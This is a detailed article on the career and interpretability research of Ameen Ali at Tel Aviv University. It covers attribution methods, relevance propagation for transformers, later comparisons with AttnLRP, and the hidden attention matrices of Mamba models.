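# Ameen Ali: his career and his research on explaining transformers and Mamba models

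## Ameen Ali's studies, collaborators and publications

Ameen Ali is a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University who studies how to explain what neural networks compute. He and Lior Wolf, a professor there, have written with various co-authors on explaining transformers, the design behind most language models, and on interpreting an alternative design called Mamba in similar terms. His more recent papers use explanations to correct trained models.

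### Attributions, attention and how to test an explanation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into scores, such as one for "dog" and one for "cat". It computes them through many layers of arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples, and nobody can tell from those settings why it produced a particular score. One kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. These numbers form a heatmap over the pixels of a photograph, while a sentence gets one number per word.

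A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are word pieces in a text and small square patches in an image. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and in every layer the tokens exchange information through attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The closer the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*, the more token *i* takes from the value of token *j*. Laid out as a table, these weights form the attention matrix:

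α = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is the length of a key, and the softmax function makes every weight positive and each row add up to 1. The attention step outputs αV, where V holds the values. If the first row of α is 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, the first token gets 70 percent of its new content from its own value, 20 percent from the second token's and 10 percent from the third's.

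This matrix shows only how tokens mix inside one layer. The output depends on many layers and on the other arithmetic between them, so the matrix alone doesn't fully explain it.

An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong about the model, so researchers use a perturbation test, which hides parts of the input in the order of their relevance scores and tracks the model's accuracy. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) ran this test in both directions. In the positive test, they blacked out pixels from the most relevant to the least. If the scores are good, accuracy should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. In the negative test, they blacked out the least relevant pixels first. Accuracy should then hold up for longer, so a larger area is better.

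A model may fail this test because black patches are unusual in photographs, rather than because it has lost information. Ali and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results and suggested blurring the patches instead of blacking them out. They also warned against using the numbers to call one model more explainable than another, since the test compares explanations of the same model.

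### Doctoral research at Tel Aviv

The evidence for Ali's career comes mostly from affiliations and acknowledgements. In the March 2024 Mamba preprint, Ali and colleagues describe the first author's contribution as part of PhD thesis research at Tel Aviv University. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, July 2025) repeats the statement and names Ali. He calls himself a PhD student at the university on his undated GitHub page, where he shares the code for two of his papers. His affiliation on a June 2026 paper is the university's School of Computer Science and AI.

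He was affiliated with Tel Aviv by December 2020, but the start of his doctorate is harder to date. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2020) includes a similar note about a PhD thesis, but it refers to the first author, Shir Gur. These papers and profiles don't mention Ali's earlier degrees, his thesis title, the completion of his doctorate or any later post.

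### Publications and co-authors

At the end of March 2026, the computer science bibliography dblp listed twelve distinct works by Ameen Ali, ten of which had appeared at conferences. Wolf co-authored all twelve, and Ali is the first author of ten of the twelve.

| Subject | Preprint | Conference | Co-authors besides Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution guided factorization | December 2020 | AAAI 2021 | Shir Gur |
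| COVID-19 detection in CT scans | March 2021 | MIDL, 2022 or 2023 | Tal Shaharabany |
| Semantic attributes | March 2021 | CLeaR 2022 | Tomer Galanti, Evgenii Zheltonozhskii, Chaim Baskin |
| Video and text matching | October 2021 | WACV 2022 | Idan Schwartz, Tamir Hazan |
| Explaining transformers | February 2022 | ICML 2022 | Thomas Schnake, Oliver Eberle, Grégoire Montavon, Klaus-Robert Müller |
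| Centered self-attention | June 2023 | SCIA 2025 | Tomer Galanti |
| Node stratification in graph networks | December 2023 | ACML 2023 | Hakan Cevikalp |
| Hidden attention of Mamba | March 2024 | ACL 2025 | Itamar Zimerman |
| Implicit attention in related recurrent models | May 2024 | ICLR 2025 | Itamar Zimerman |
| Copying bias in language models | October 2024 | EACL 2026 (Findings) | Ivan Titov |
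| Pruning detrimental neurons | July 2025 | none listed | Shahar Katz, Ivan Titov |
| Hallucination in vision-language models | November 2025 | none listed | Tamim Zoabi |

dblp lists the CT paper under MIDL 2022, but ML Anthology's *Ali, Ameen* page lists it under MIDL 2023. His papers are also indexed under different forms of his name, so a search for only one form will miss some of them. The ACL Anthology lists his ACL and EACL papers under *Ameen Ali Ali*, and ML Anthology has a second author page, *Ali, Ameen Ali*, with the ICLR 2025 and CLeaR 2022 papers.

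Zimerman, also at Tel Aviv, shares equal credit with Ali for the 2024 Mamba preprint and led the paper that followed it. Schnake, Eberle, Montavon and Müller belong to the TU Berlin group behind the 2022 transformer method. Their co-authorship with Ali does not show that he spent time in Berlin. Titov, of the universities of Edinburgh and Amsterdam, joined the work on pruning. Liran Ringel and Yaniv Romano, of the Technion in Haifa, are more recent co-authors and do not yet appear in dblp's list.

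### The early papers, 2020 to 2023

Ali's first listed paper deals with a fault in heatmaps meant to show a classifier's evidence for a given class. For a picture of a dog and a cat, several older methods produce much the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Gur and colleagues blamed what they called saliency bias, in which the network's strongest activations dominate the map whichever class is chosen.

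Their algorithm works back from the output one layer at a time, using two signals. The gradient measures how much the score would change if a value changed slightly. Relevance is the share of the score that each value has been assigned so far. At every layer, the algorithm uses relevance to split the image into foreground and background, adds the result to the relevance scores, and shifts them so that their total stays the same. In the negative perturbation test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method reached an area of 38.9, barely above the best rival's 38.7. It had a clearer lead in outlining objects, labelling 77.5 percent of pixels correctly on the PASCAL VOC photographs, against 73.1 percent for the next best method.

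In *Explainability Guided Multi-Site COVID-19 CT Classification*, Ali, Shaharabany and Wolf (2021) used heatmaps of the evidence in lung scans to guide training. The scans came from two sites, and the heatmaps came from an older method called class activation mapping. They pasted pieces of one scan into another to make new training images, and used the heatmap to set how much of each label the mixture should carry. They also trained the network to give similar representations to the two most relevant patches of a scan, similar representations to the two least relevant, and different representations across the two pairs. At test time, they masked the most relevant patches in 31 steps and flipped the diagnosis if more than half of the masked copies contradicted it with enough confidence.

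Performance rose from just over 90 percent to over 95 percent on the larger site, and from the high 70s to almost 90 percent on the smaller one. On the larger site, a plain network without the heatmap techniques scored slightly below the earlier methods, so the gain there came from those techniques. On the smaller site, the plain network already scored around 85 percent, so the techniques account for only part of the gain.

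A heatmap shows where a network found its evidence, and a person still has to work out what the evidence was. Ali, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Recovery of Semantic Attributes*, made this objection themselves, and added that many heatmap methods are biased toward image edges and fail basic sanity checks. They wanted a network that learns to name bird species and, without ever seeing a list of traits, comes to rely on the traits that zoologists use. Their network reduces each image to a short code of discrete features. Two classifiers then read the code: a small neural network G and a decision tree T, which sorts images through simple yes-or-no questions. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

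L(G, y) + L(G, T)

The first term measures how far G is from the true labels y, and the second measures how far G is from the tree, which is itself trained to imitate G. The second term pushes the features toward a form that the tree can split with simple questions. Ali and colleagues hypothesized that such features would mean something to people. They found that the features correlated highly with traits that people had defined, with a small loss in accuracy.

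*Video and Text Matching with Conditioned Embeddings* (Ali, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) encodes each video afresh for each text, whereas search systems usually encode every video and every text once and then compare the codes. The model scores every frame against every word, sums the scores, and gives more weight to the frames and words that match. For a query about frying onions and adding carrots, the frames with onions and carrots count most. A user can see which frames these were, so the method also helps explain its matches. On ActivityNet, a collection of videos of human activities, the model ranked the right video first for 58.8 percent of paragraphs, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier method.

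However, the model has to recompute the encoding for every pair, and a full run over the test set took about 50 minutes. Ali and colleagues cut this to about seven minutes by first using a faster method to pick 50 candidates.

The two 2023 papers concern how networks work more than how to explain them. Both start from oversmoothing, the tendency of deep networks to make all their tokens alike. The problem is familiar in graph neural networks, which process items joined by links, such as papers that cite each other. Each item, called a node, repeatedly takes in information from its neighbours. In *Degree-based stratification of nodes in Graph Neural Networks*, Ali, Wolf and Cevikalp (2023) noticed that nodes with few links are harder to classify. On CiteSeer, a network of academic papers, a standard model correctly classified 61 percent of these nodes, compared with 90 percent of the well-connected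 ones. Ali and his colleagues gave the two groups separate weights.

Accuracy rose consistently, by one to two percentage points across three datasets and three kinds of network. Doubling the weights might have helped on its own, so Ali and colleagues also split the nodes at random into groups of the same sizes. The random split made accuracy slightly worse than before, which is good evidence that the number of links matters.

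Ali, Galanti and Wolf (2023), in *Centered Self-Attention Layers*, traced oversmoothing in transformers to the attention matrix itself. Its rows are positive and add up to 1. Such a matrix has one eigenvalue equal to 1, while all the others lie between −1 and 1; an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one particular direction. A deep network applies attention again and again, and the smaller factors die out: 0.9 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.00003. Only one direction survives, and every token ends up as a multiple of the same list of numbers. The remedy is to subtract 1/n from each weight, where n is the number of tokens:

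(softmax(QKᵀ / √d) − 11ᵀ / n) V

Here 11ᵀ is a table filled with ones. Each row now adds up to 0, which removes the direction that would otherwise win.

With one classifier on the last layer of an image transformer, the correction roughly doubled the overlap between the heatmap and the real object, from 28.1 to 56.1 percent. In graph networks, it made deep models much more accurate, but they still did worse than shallow ones. On Cora, another citation network, with each method tuned separately, a plain 32-layer network reached 20 percent accuracy and the corrected one 71 percent, while a plain two-layer network reached 81 percent. The proof covers less than the experiments do. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that it applies to simplified transformers, without the normalisation layers and shortcut connections of real ones, and mainly describes networks before training.

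### Reasons for explaining models

Ali and his co-authors give practical reasons for explainability in their papers. Gur and colleagues argued that heatmaps let people check that a classifier relies on the relevant part of an image rather than a spurious association, and help with debugging. They also had in mind a "computer user", meaning other software that can use a heatmap, for instance to outline objects.

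In their 2022 paper on transformers, Ali and his co-authors also gave fairness as a reason for explaining models. They named recruiting as a sensitive use in which explanations could help check whether a model treats people fairly, and they presented better explanations as a step toward safer, more transparent and fairer machine learning. In 2024 Ali and colleagues similarly argued that without explanation methods, developers would struggle to debug Mamba models and organisations might be unable to use them in socially sensitive fields. Neither these papers nor his GitHub page includes a statement by Ali on AI risk or governance.

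The early experiments give stronger evidence that heatmaps help a "computer user" than that they help a human one. On the larger set of lung scans, heatmaps measurably improved a classifier. Neither the 2020 heatmap paper nor the CT paper tested whether people who saw the heatmaps found more errors or judged more accurately when to trust a network.

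## The 2022 method for explaining transformers, written with TU Berlin researchers

Ali's 2020 heatmap algorithm kept the total relevance constant from layer to layer. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) based their explanations of transformers on the same requirement. They showed that a popular method violates it in two places and fixed both with small changes to a model's code. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

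### Gradient × Input and relevance propagation

The popular method is Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input xᵢ by the gradient of the output score f with respect to it:

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and both inputs equal 1, the scores are 3 and 2. They add up to the output, 5, so each score is a share of it. Researchers call this property conservation. Multiplying the inputs together breaks it. If f = x₁x₂ and the inputs are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but each input scores 6, for a total of 12.

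Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a framework from 2015, passes a network's output score backwards through its layers as relevance. It requires conservation, meaning that all the relevance that reaches a layer must go on to the layer below.

Gradient × Input can be rewritten as an LRP rule. Suppose a layer turns inputs xᵢ into outputs yⱼ. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient at xᵢ is the sum over j of (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂yⱼ). Multiplying by xᵢ, and writing ∂f/∂yⱼ as R(yⱼ)/yⱼ, gives:

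R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

This form let Ali and colleagues check, for each kind of layer, whether the relevance below it equals the relevance above it.

### Where conservation fails

The first failure is in the attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention step inside each layer. A head computes yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, where pᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token j gives to token i. The input enters this formula twice, once as the content xᵢ and once inside the weight, which the model computes from the same tokens. Ali and colleagues proved that the relevances then satisfy:

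Σ R(inputs) = Σ R(outputs) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(qⱼ, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂yⱼ

Here qⱼ holds the match scores between queries and keys before the softmax turns them into weights, and Covⱼ measures how much those scores vary together with the contents x. The extra term is zero if they don't vary together, but they usually do, because the model computes the scores from the contents.

In a small example, two tokens are the single numbers 2 and 4, with weights 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. This output is also the score to explain, and each token's match score is its value times a number set by the querying token. Gradient × Input gives the first token 1.91, the second 0.18 and the querying token −0.41, a total of 1.68 instead of 2.5. The second token contributed 1.0 to the output but scores almost nothing, because raising its value would also lower its weight. Gradient × Input correctly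 describes the effect of a small change but poorly explains where the 2.5 came from.

The other failure is in LayerNorm, a step that rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − E[x]) / √(ε + Var[x])

E[x] and Var[x] are the mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Under Gradient × Input, the total relevance below this step equals the total above it multiplied by 1 − Var/(ε + Var). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains.

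The sum of the Gradient × Input scores measures how the output changes when every input grows by the same percentage. LayerNorm divides this growth out, so the output barely changes and the sum is close to zero. Individual scores can still be large, with positive and negative ones cancelling out, so the method may still rank words usefully.

### The remedy

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants while they compute the explanation. The head is then an ordinary weighted sum, and each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

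R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

In the example, the first token contributed 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and the second 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, so the relevance of 2.5 splits into 1.5 and 1.0. The researchers also treat the LayerNorm scale, 1/√(ε + Var[x]), as a constant.

A programmer can implement these rules with detach(), a command in the software library PyTorch that keeps a number's value but makes the gradient calculation treat it as fixed. The programmer applies it to the attention weights in every head and to the denominator in every LayerNorm, then runs ordinary Gradient × Input. The model's predictions stay the same, and the gradient calculation becomes simpler and faster. On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, an explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for unmodified Gradient × Input.

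Ali and colleagues cite earlier work as a precedent for the attention rule. That work treated similar weights as constants in LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences.

They also checked conservation on two trained models, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. Their method's scores added up to nearly the model's output, and they attributed the small gaps to biases, the constants that a layer adds regardless of the input. For the digits, the Gradient × Input totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

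### Results in 2022

The main tests covered nine datasets: two of film reviews, three of tweets, two of dialogue, one of molecules and one of handwritten digits cut into patches. For text, the activation test starts with placeholder tokens and restores the words from most to least relevant. A good explanation should give a large area under the curve of the model's probability for the correct class. The pruning test removes the least relevant words first and measures the squared change in the output, which should be small.

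| Dataset and test | Gradient × Input | Attention change only | LayerNorm change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, activation | .847 | .855 | .907 | .908 |
| Tweet emotions, activation | .652 | .675 | .735 | .750 |
| IMDB film reviews, activation | .920 | .911 | .935 | .939 |
| SST-2, pruning error | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| Tweet emotions, pruning error | 2.09 | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
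| Meld-S dialogue, pruning error | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.48 |

With both changes, the method outperformed every other method that Ali and colleagues ran, including a 2021 method from Wolf's own group, on all nine datasets and in both tests. Some margins were small. On the digits, the activation score rose only from .942 to .948.

Most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm change, which accounted for nearly all of the gain in the SST-2 activation test. The attention change alone slightly worsened some results, including the IMDB activation score and the Meld-S pruning error. It helped more in combination. In SST-2 pruning, adding it to the LayerNorm change cut the error from 1.78 to 1.56.

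The models for molecules and digits had only two layers, and the SST-2 classifier was right only 81.3 percent of the time. The experiments therefore didn't show how well the method would work on large language models.

### Names in film reviews

Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in a version of the compact public language model DistilBERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used it to explain the difference between the model's positive and negative scores, and collected the relevance it assigned to people's names.

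Ali and colleagues found no consistent bias for female or male names. Male names were more common, but the relevance scores of the two groups had similar distributions. Among individual names, "Lee", "Barry" and "Coen" pushed reviews most strongly toward positive, while "Saddam Hussein", "Castro" and "Chan" pushed them toward negative. The researchers took this as a sign of bias toward certain categories of name, with common Western male names at the positive end.

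The evidence for that conclusion is weak. In a film review, "Coen" and "Chan" probably refer to film-makers or actors, so the scores may reflect those people's reputations rather than the names' origins. A direct test would be to replace one name with another in the same review and see whether the classification changes. Ali and colleagues chose to avoid artificial test sentences because a model can behave erratically on text unlike its training data. Their study shows which names the classifier responded to, but not why.

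### The missing query and key path

Because the 2022 rule treats attention weights as constants, no relevance reaches the queries and keys, which decide where attention goes. In the two-number example, the querying token's score goes from −0.41 to 0. A token can still receive relevance for the content it passes on, but not for directing attention. If a question begins with "when", that word may matter mostly because it steers the model toward a date in the text, and the method would miss this.

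Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, made this their main objection. They work mostly at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. Their method splits the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value. In the example, the first token's 1.5 becomes 0.75 for its value and 0.75 for its weight, and the second token's 1.0 becomes 0.5 and 0.5. The weights' share then passes back through the softmax to the match scores:

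R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ))

Relevance then passes from the weights to the queries and keys. This step does not conserve relevance among the inputs. In the example, the weights receive 1.25, but the two match scores receive 0.21 and −0.41. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias in the softmax. They argue that this bias is real because the softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when every match score is zero.

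They kept the 2022 treatment of LayerNorm and derived it from a more general theory, but they disagree with Ali and colleagues about attention.

Later comparisons of the two methods have mixed results. In the table, "area" is the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant inputs first and one for removing the most relevant inputs first. Higher values are better in every row.

| Tested by | Model and task | Measure | 2022 method | AttnLRP |
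|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Area | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Area | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Top token in the answer | .50 | .96 |
| | Flan-T5-XL, questions | Top token in the answer | .91 | .94 |
| | Vision transformer, photographs | Area, both with noise reduction | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Arras and colleagues | BERT base, grammar | Subject in top two tokens | .688 | .775 |
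| | GPT-2 XL, grammar | Subject in top two tokens | .823 | .779 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B, grammar | Subject in top two tokens | .747 | .885 |
| You and colleagues | BERT, SST-2 | Correlation with removal | .52 | .22 |
| | BERT, IMDB | Correlation with removal | .26 | .25 |

The largest gap is on Mixtral, which sends each token through selected "expert" subnetworks. Choosing the experts involves another softmax, and the experts contain further multiplications, so an explanation method must handle more nonlinear steps. On the vision transformer, the 2022 method scored only 2.53 as published, but 6.06 after Achtibat and colleagues added a rule that reduces noise by dampening contributions that work against each other. They called the remaining difference minimal for standard vision models and recommended skipping the softmax in those models if speed matters.

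Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested explanation methods on a task with a known answer. A model must choose between a singular and a plural verb, so a good explanation should point to the verb's subject. On about 29,000 real sentences, AttnLRP did better than the 2022 method on the BERT and Llama 3 models but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. A third method, ALTI-Logit, which also holds the attention weights constant, found the subject most often on GPT-2.

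Arras and colleagues also found that the original 2022 code applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions in the rest of the network. They tested a completed version. Their paper shares two authors with the AttnLRP paper, so the results favouring AttnLRP on large models come from overlapping groups.

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion more favourable to Ali's method. They removed one token at a time, recorded how much the output changed, and compared these changes with each method's scores. On SST-2, the 2022 method's scores agreed with the changes much better than AttnLRP's did. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two methods were almost equal. Ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. You, Zeng and colleagues suggest that AttnLRP approximates the softmax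 by its local slope, which can miss the larger effect of removing a token.

They also proved that AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order of calculation. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, AttnLRP assigns the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4), although both networks compute the same function. Removing any one of the inputs changes the output by 24 in both cases.

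This is good evidence that sending relevance through the softmax can make an explanation worse, but it comes from BERT and small test networks. You and colleagues also warn that masking a token may give the model unusual input. AttnLRP is the better-supported choice on the Llama models, which both Achtibat's and Arras's groups tested. On other models, the ranking depends on the model and the test.

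### Adding relevance for position

A transformer has no built-in representation of word order, so designers supply each token's position separately. *Revisiting LRP*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Bakish, Zimerman, Wolf and colleagues, argued that earlier LRP methods ignored this positional information.

Some models add a list of position numbers to each token's representation at the start. Positional LRP divides the relevance between the two parts in proportion to their size. If a token contributes 3 and its position contributes 1 to a sum of 4, three quarters of the relevance goes to the token and one quarter to the position. Bakish and colleagues proved that leaving out the position's share breaks conservation. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2022 conservation check by counting the combined representation as the input, but that doesn't show how much of a score is due to position.

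Many newer language models, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. For these models, the new rules collect relevance from the queries and keys. The 2022 method's attention rule passes no relevance to the queries and keys, so the new rules cannot be added to it for these models. Bakish and colleagues therefore built on AttnLRP. They compared their results with AttnLRP and gave no figures comparing them with the 2022 method.

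The gains were mostly modest. With Llama 2 7B on film reviews, the activation score rose from .779 to .796 and the error in the same test fell from 7.63 to 6.52. With Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, the activation score rose from .365 to .377. In image models, the new method did better in every test that removed the least relevant patches first, by about four points on average for the predicted class. In tests that removed the most relevant patches first, it did worse than AttnLRP in half of the cases, by at most 1.2 points.

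The language results depend on how the method combines positional scores across layers. It keeps a separate score for each layer and adds up only the positive ones. Without this step, the Llama 2 activation score fell to .759, below AttnLRP's. Because the method discards negative scores, the final numbers may not add up to the output, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

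In *RelP* (2025), Rezaei Jafari, Eberle (also a co-author of the 2022 paper) and colleagues used the LayerNorm rule to find which internal parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour, rather than to score input words. The standard test, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt, replaces one part's values with those from another prompt, and measures the change in the output. Repeating this for every part is slow. A faster method estimates all the effects from gradients, but its estimates can be badly wrong, partly because of LayerNorm.

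RelP replaces those gradients with LRP coefficients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to identify who received an object. In GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates for the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, had a correlation of .006 with the true patching results. RelP reached .956. The gain was smaller on Qwen2-7B, from .471 to .622. RelP uses the 2022 LayerNorm rule but not the 2022 attention rule. It also changes how relevance passes through activation functions, so the gains can't be attributed to the LayerNorm rule alone.

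The detach technique is now also used with AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues showed that a modified Gradient × Input calculation gives the same scores as AttnLRP's explicit rules. The modified calculation ran almost twice as fast as the explicit rules on BERT and about one and a half times as fast on a small Llama model. AttnLRP has a software library, LXT, which its maintainers describe as under active development.

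*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP in this form to forecasting transformers. It averages the absolute relevance of each input to estimate how strongly the forecast depends on that input. Only the order of these averages matters here, so the scores do not have to add up to the forecast.

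## The hidden attention of Mamba models, written with Itamar Zimerman

The 2022 method starts from a transformer's attention weights. Mamba, a design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes no such weights. It processes a sequence one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The computation it needs therefore grows in proportion to the sequence's length, while the computation for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the length.

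In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali and colleagues showed that Mamba's memory updates imply an attention matrix, and they used that matrix to explain the models. The preprint came out in March 2024, and a revised version appeared in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

### From memory updates to a matrix

Mamba represents each token as a list of numbers, called channels, and keeps a separate memory for each channel. At step t, one channel computes:

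h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the input, y_t is the output and h_t is the memory, a short list of N numbers. Ā_t determines how much of the old memory the layer keeps, B̄_t how strongly the new input enters, and C_t how the layer reads the memory. Earlier state-space models kept these three settings fixed at every step. Mamba computes them from the current token, so it can keep some information and discard the rest.

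The memory starts at zero, so h₁ = B̄₁x₁ and h₂ = Ā₂B̄₁x₁ + B̄₂x₂. Continuing in this way turns every output into a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

y = α̃x, where α̃_{i,j} = C_i (Ā_i … Ā_{j+1}) B̄_j

The entry α̃_{i,j} measures how much Mamba's output at token *i* depends on token *j*. It is zero if *j* comes after *i*, because Mamba hasn't read token *j* yet.

Suppose there are three tokens, the memory is a single number, every B̄ and C equals 1, Ā₂ = 0.5 and Ā₃ = 0.8. The matrix is then:

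| | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

With inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the last row gives 0.4 + 1.6 + 3 = 5. Updating the memory step by step gives 1, then 2.5, then 5, so the two calculations agree. If the third token sets Ā₃ to 0.1 instead, the last row becomes 0.05, 0.1, 1, and the layer keeps little of the earlier inputs.

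### Differences from transformer attention

In a transformer, the match between two tokens depends only on the query of one and the key of the other. Ali and colleagues derived an approximate counterpart for Mamba:

α̃_{i,j} ≈ Q̃_i H̃_{i,j} K̃_j

Q̃_i comes from the later token and K̃_j from the earlier one, like a query and a key. The extra factor H̃_{i,j} depends on the tokens from *j*+1 to *i*, each of which can weaken the memory of *j*.

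Mamba also has no softmax, so its weights can be negative and a row need not add up to 1. The last row of the example adds up to 2.2. In the preprint, Ali and colleagues reported that Mamba's layers smooth tokens together less than transformer attention does, which connects the work to Ali's 2023 paper on oversmoothing.

A Mamba layer also yields far more matrices than a transformer layer. Each channel has N matrices, one for each number in its memory, and these matrices sum to α̃. The smallest Vision Mamba, a version for images, has 384 channels, while a transformer of similar size has three attention heads. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has about 100N times as many matrices, too many for a person to inspect one by one.

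Attention without a softmax is known as linear attention, and other researchers also connected it to state-space models in 2024. According to *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, by Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), Dao and Gu's *Transformers are SSMs*, from May 2024, proved that a certain class of state-space models is equivalent to a subclass of linear-attention transformers. Dao and Gu also introduced Mamba-2, which has a simpler memory update. Han, Wang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, recast Mamba as a variant of the linear-attention transformer. Ali and colleagues say they were the first to write Mamba's layer in this form, and their preprint predates Dao and Gu's by two months. Dao and Gu's theory covers a broader family of models. The distinctive contribution of Ali and colleagues' paper is its explanation tools.

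### Two explanation tools

The first tool adapts Attention Rollout, a 2020 method for transformers that follows influence through all the layers. For each layer, it averages the matrices over the channels and adds the identity matrix, which represents the shortcut that carries each token past the layer unchanged. It then multiplies the resulting matrices together across layers. If token 3 draws on token 2 with weight 0.8 in one layer, and token 2 draws on token 1 with weight 0.5 in the layer below, that path adds 0.4 to token 1's influence on token 3.

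Image classifiers of this kind predict the class from an extra class token. The row for this token gives one score per image patch, which together form the heatmap. Vision Mamba processes the patches in both directions, so the method adds the matrices for the two directions before taking this row.

Rollout produces the same map whichever class a user asks about. The second tool, Mamba-Attribution, is specific to a class. It adapts a 2021 transformer method from Wolf's group and replaces each layer's matrix with:

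β̃ = I + (mean(∇ŷ′) ⊙ mean(α̃))⁺

Here I is the identity matrix, ∇ŷ′ is the gradient for the chosen class at the output of the Mamba block, and both means are over the channels. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ⁺ means that negative results are set to zero. The transformer version uses LRP scores in place of α̃. Ali and colleagues switched to α̃ because the hidden attention matrices gave better maps in their experiments.

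### Results on images and text

Ali and colleagues first checked how well the heatmaps outlined objects in ImageNet photographs. With rollout, Mamba's maps labelled 71.01 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 66.84 percent for a transformer of similar size. With the class-specific methods, the transformer's maps were more accurate, at 79.26 percent compared with 74.72 percent for Mamba's. They concluded that Mamba's matrices are about as useful for explanation as a transformer's, and repeated that such figures don't show which model is more explainable.

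The maps also showed a positional bias in which patches near the class token had more influence on it, whether the token was in the middle of the sequence or at one end.

For text, they tested Mamba language models on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, without training them for the task. They compared the results with those for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. As in the 2022 tests, a higher activation score and a lower pruning error are better.

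| Model | Activation | Pruning error |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.3B | .915 | 1.765 |
| Pythia 1.4B | .909 | 1.832 |
| Mamba 2.8B | .918 | 1.239 |
| Pythia 2.8B | .920 | 1.255 |

Setting negative values to zero raised the smaller Mamba model's activation score from .756 to .915 and pixel accuracy on the photographs from 68.15 to 74.72 percent. Changing the type of average had mixed results. Multiplying the channels' matrices entry by entry raised rollout's pixel accuracy from 71.01 to 74.04 percent but lowered its average precision from 80.78 to 74.16.

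Ali and colleagues also used Mamba-Attribution with AMPLIFY, an existing technique that uses explanations from a small model to improve the prompts given to a larger one. Accuracy rose from 44.5 to 53.1 percent on a sarcasm task and from 52.1 to 53.6 percent on a common-sense test. The experiment didn't compare Mamba-Attribution with other explanation methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Mamba-Attribution and how much from AMPLIFY itself.

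### What a single channel can compute

The paper also includes a theorem that one Mamba channel can represent every function that one attention head can, but not the reverse.

For the second half, the proof uses a counting task. Given a string of zeros and ones, the layer must report how many ones in a row it has just seen, so 1, 1, 0, 1 should give 1, 2, 0, 1. A Mamba channel can do this by setting Ā_t equal to the input: a one keeps the count and a zero erases it. (The recurrence printed in the proof, h_t = h_{t−1} + x_t, leaves out this factor and would never reset.)

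A single attention head fails on strings of three tokens. To output 2 for the string 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the string 0, 0, 1, it has to weight all the tokens equally and multiply their average by 3. It then counts the ones, so it outputs 2 for the string 1, 0, 1, where the correct answer is 1.

To prove the first half, Ali and colleagues set Ā to 1, so earlier inputs don't fade and each weight is just the product of a query and a key, as in attention without the softmax. In an appendix, they state the result more cautiously, saying that Mamba's layer is more expressive than linear attention and "not strictly less expressive" than softmax attention.

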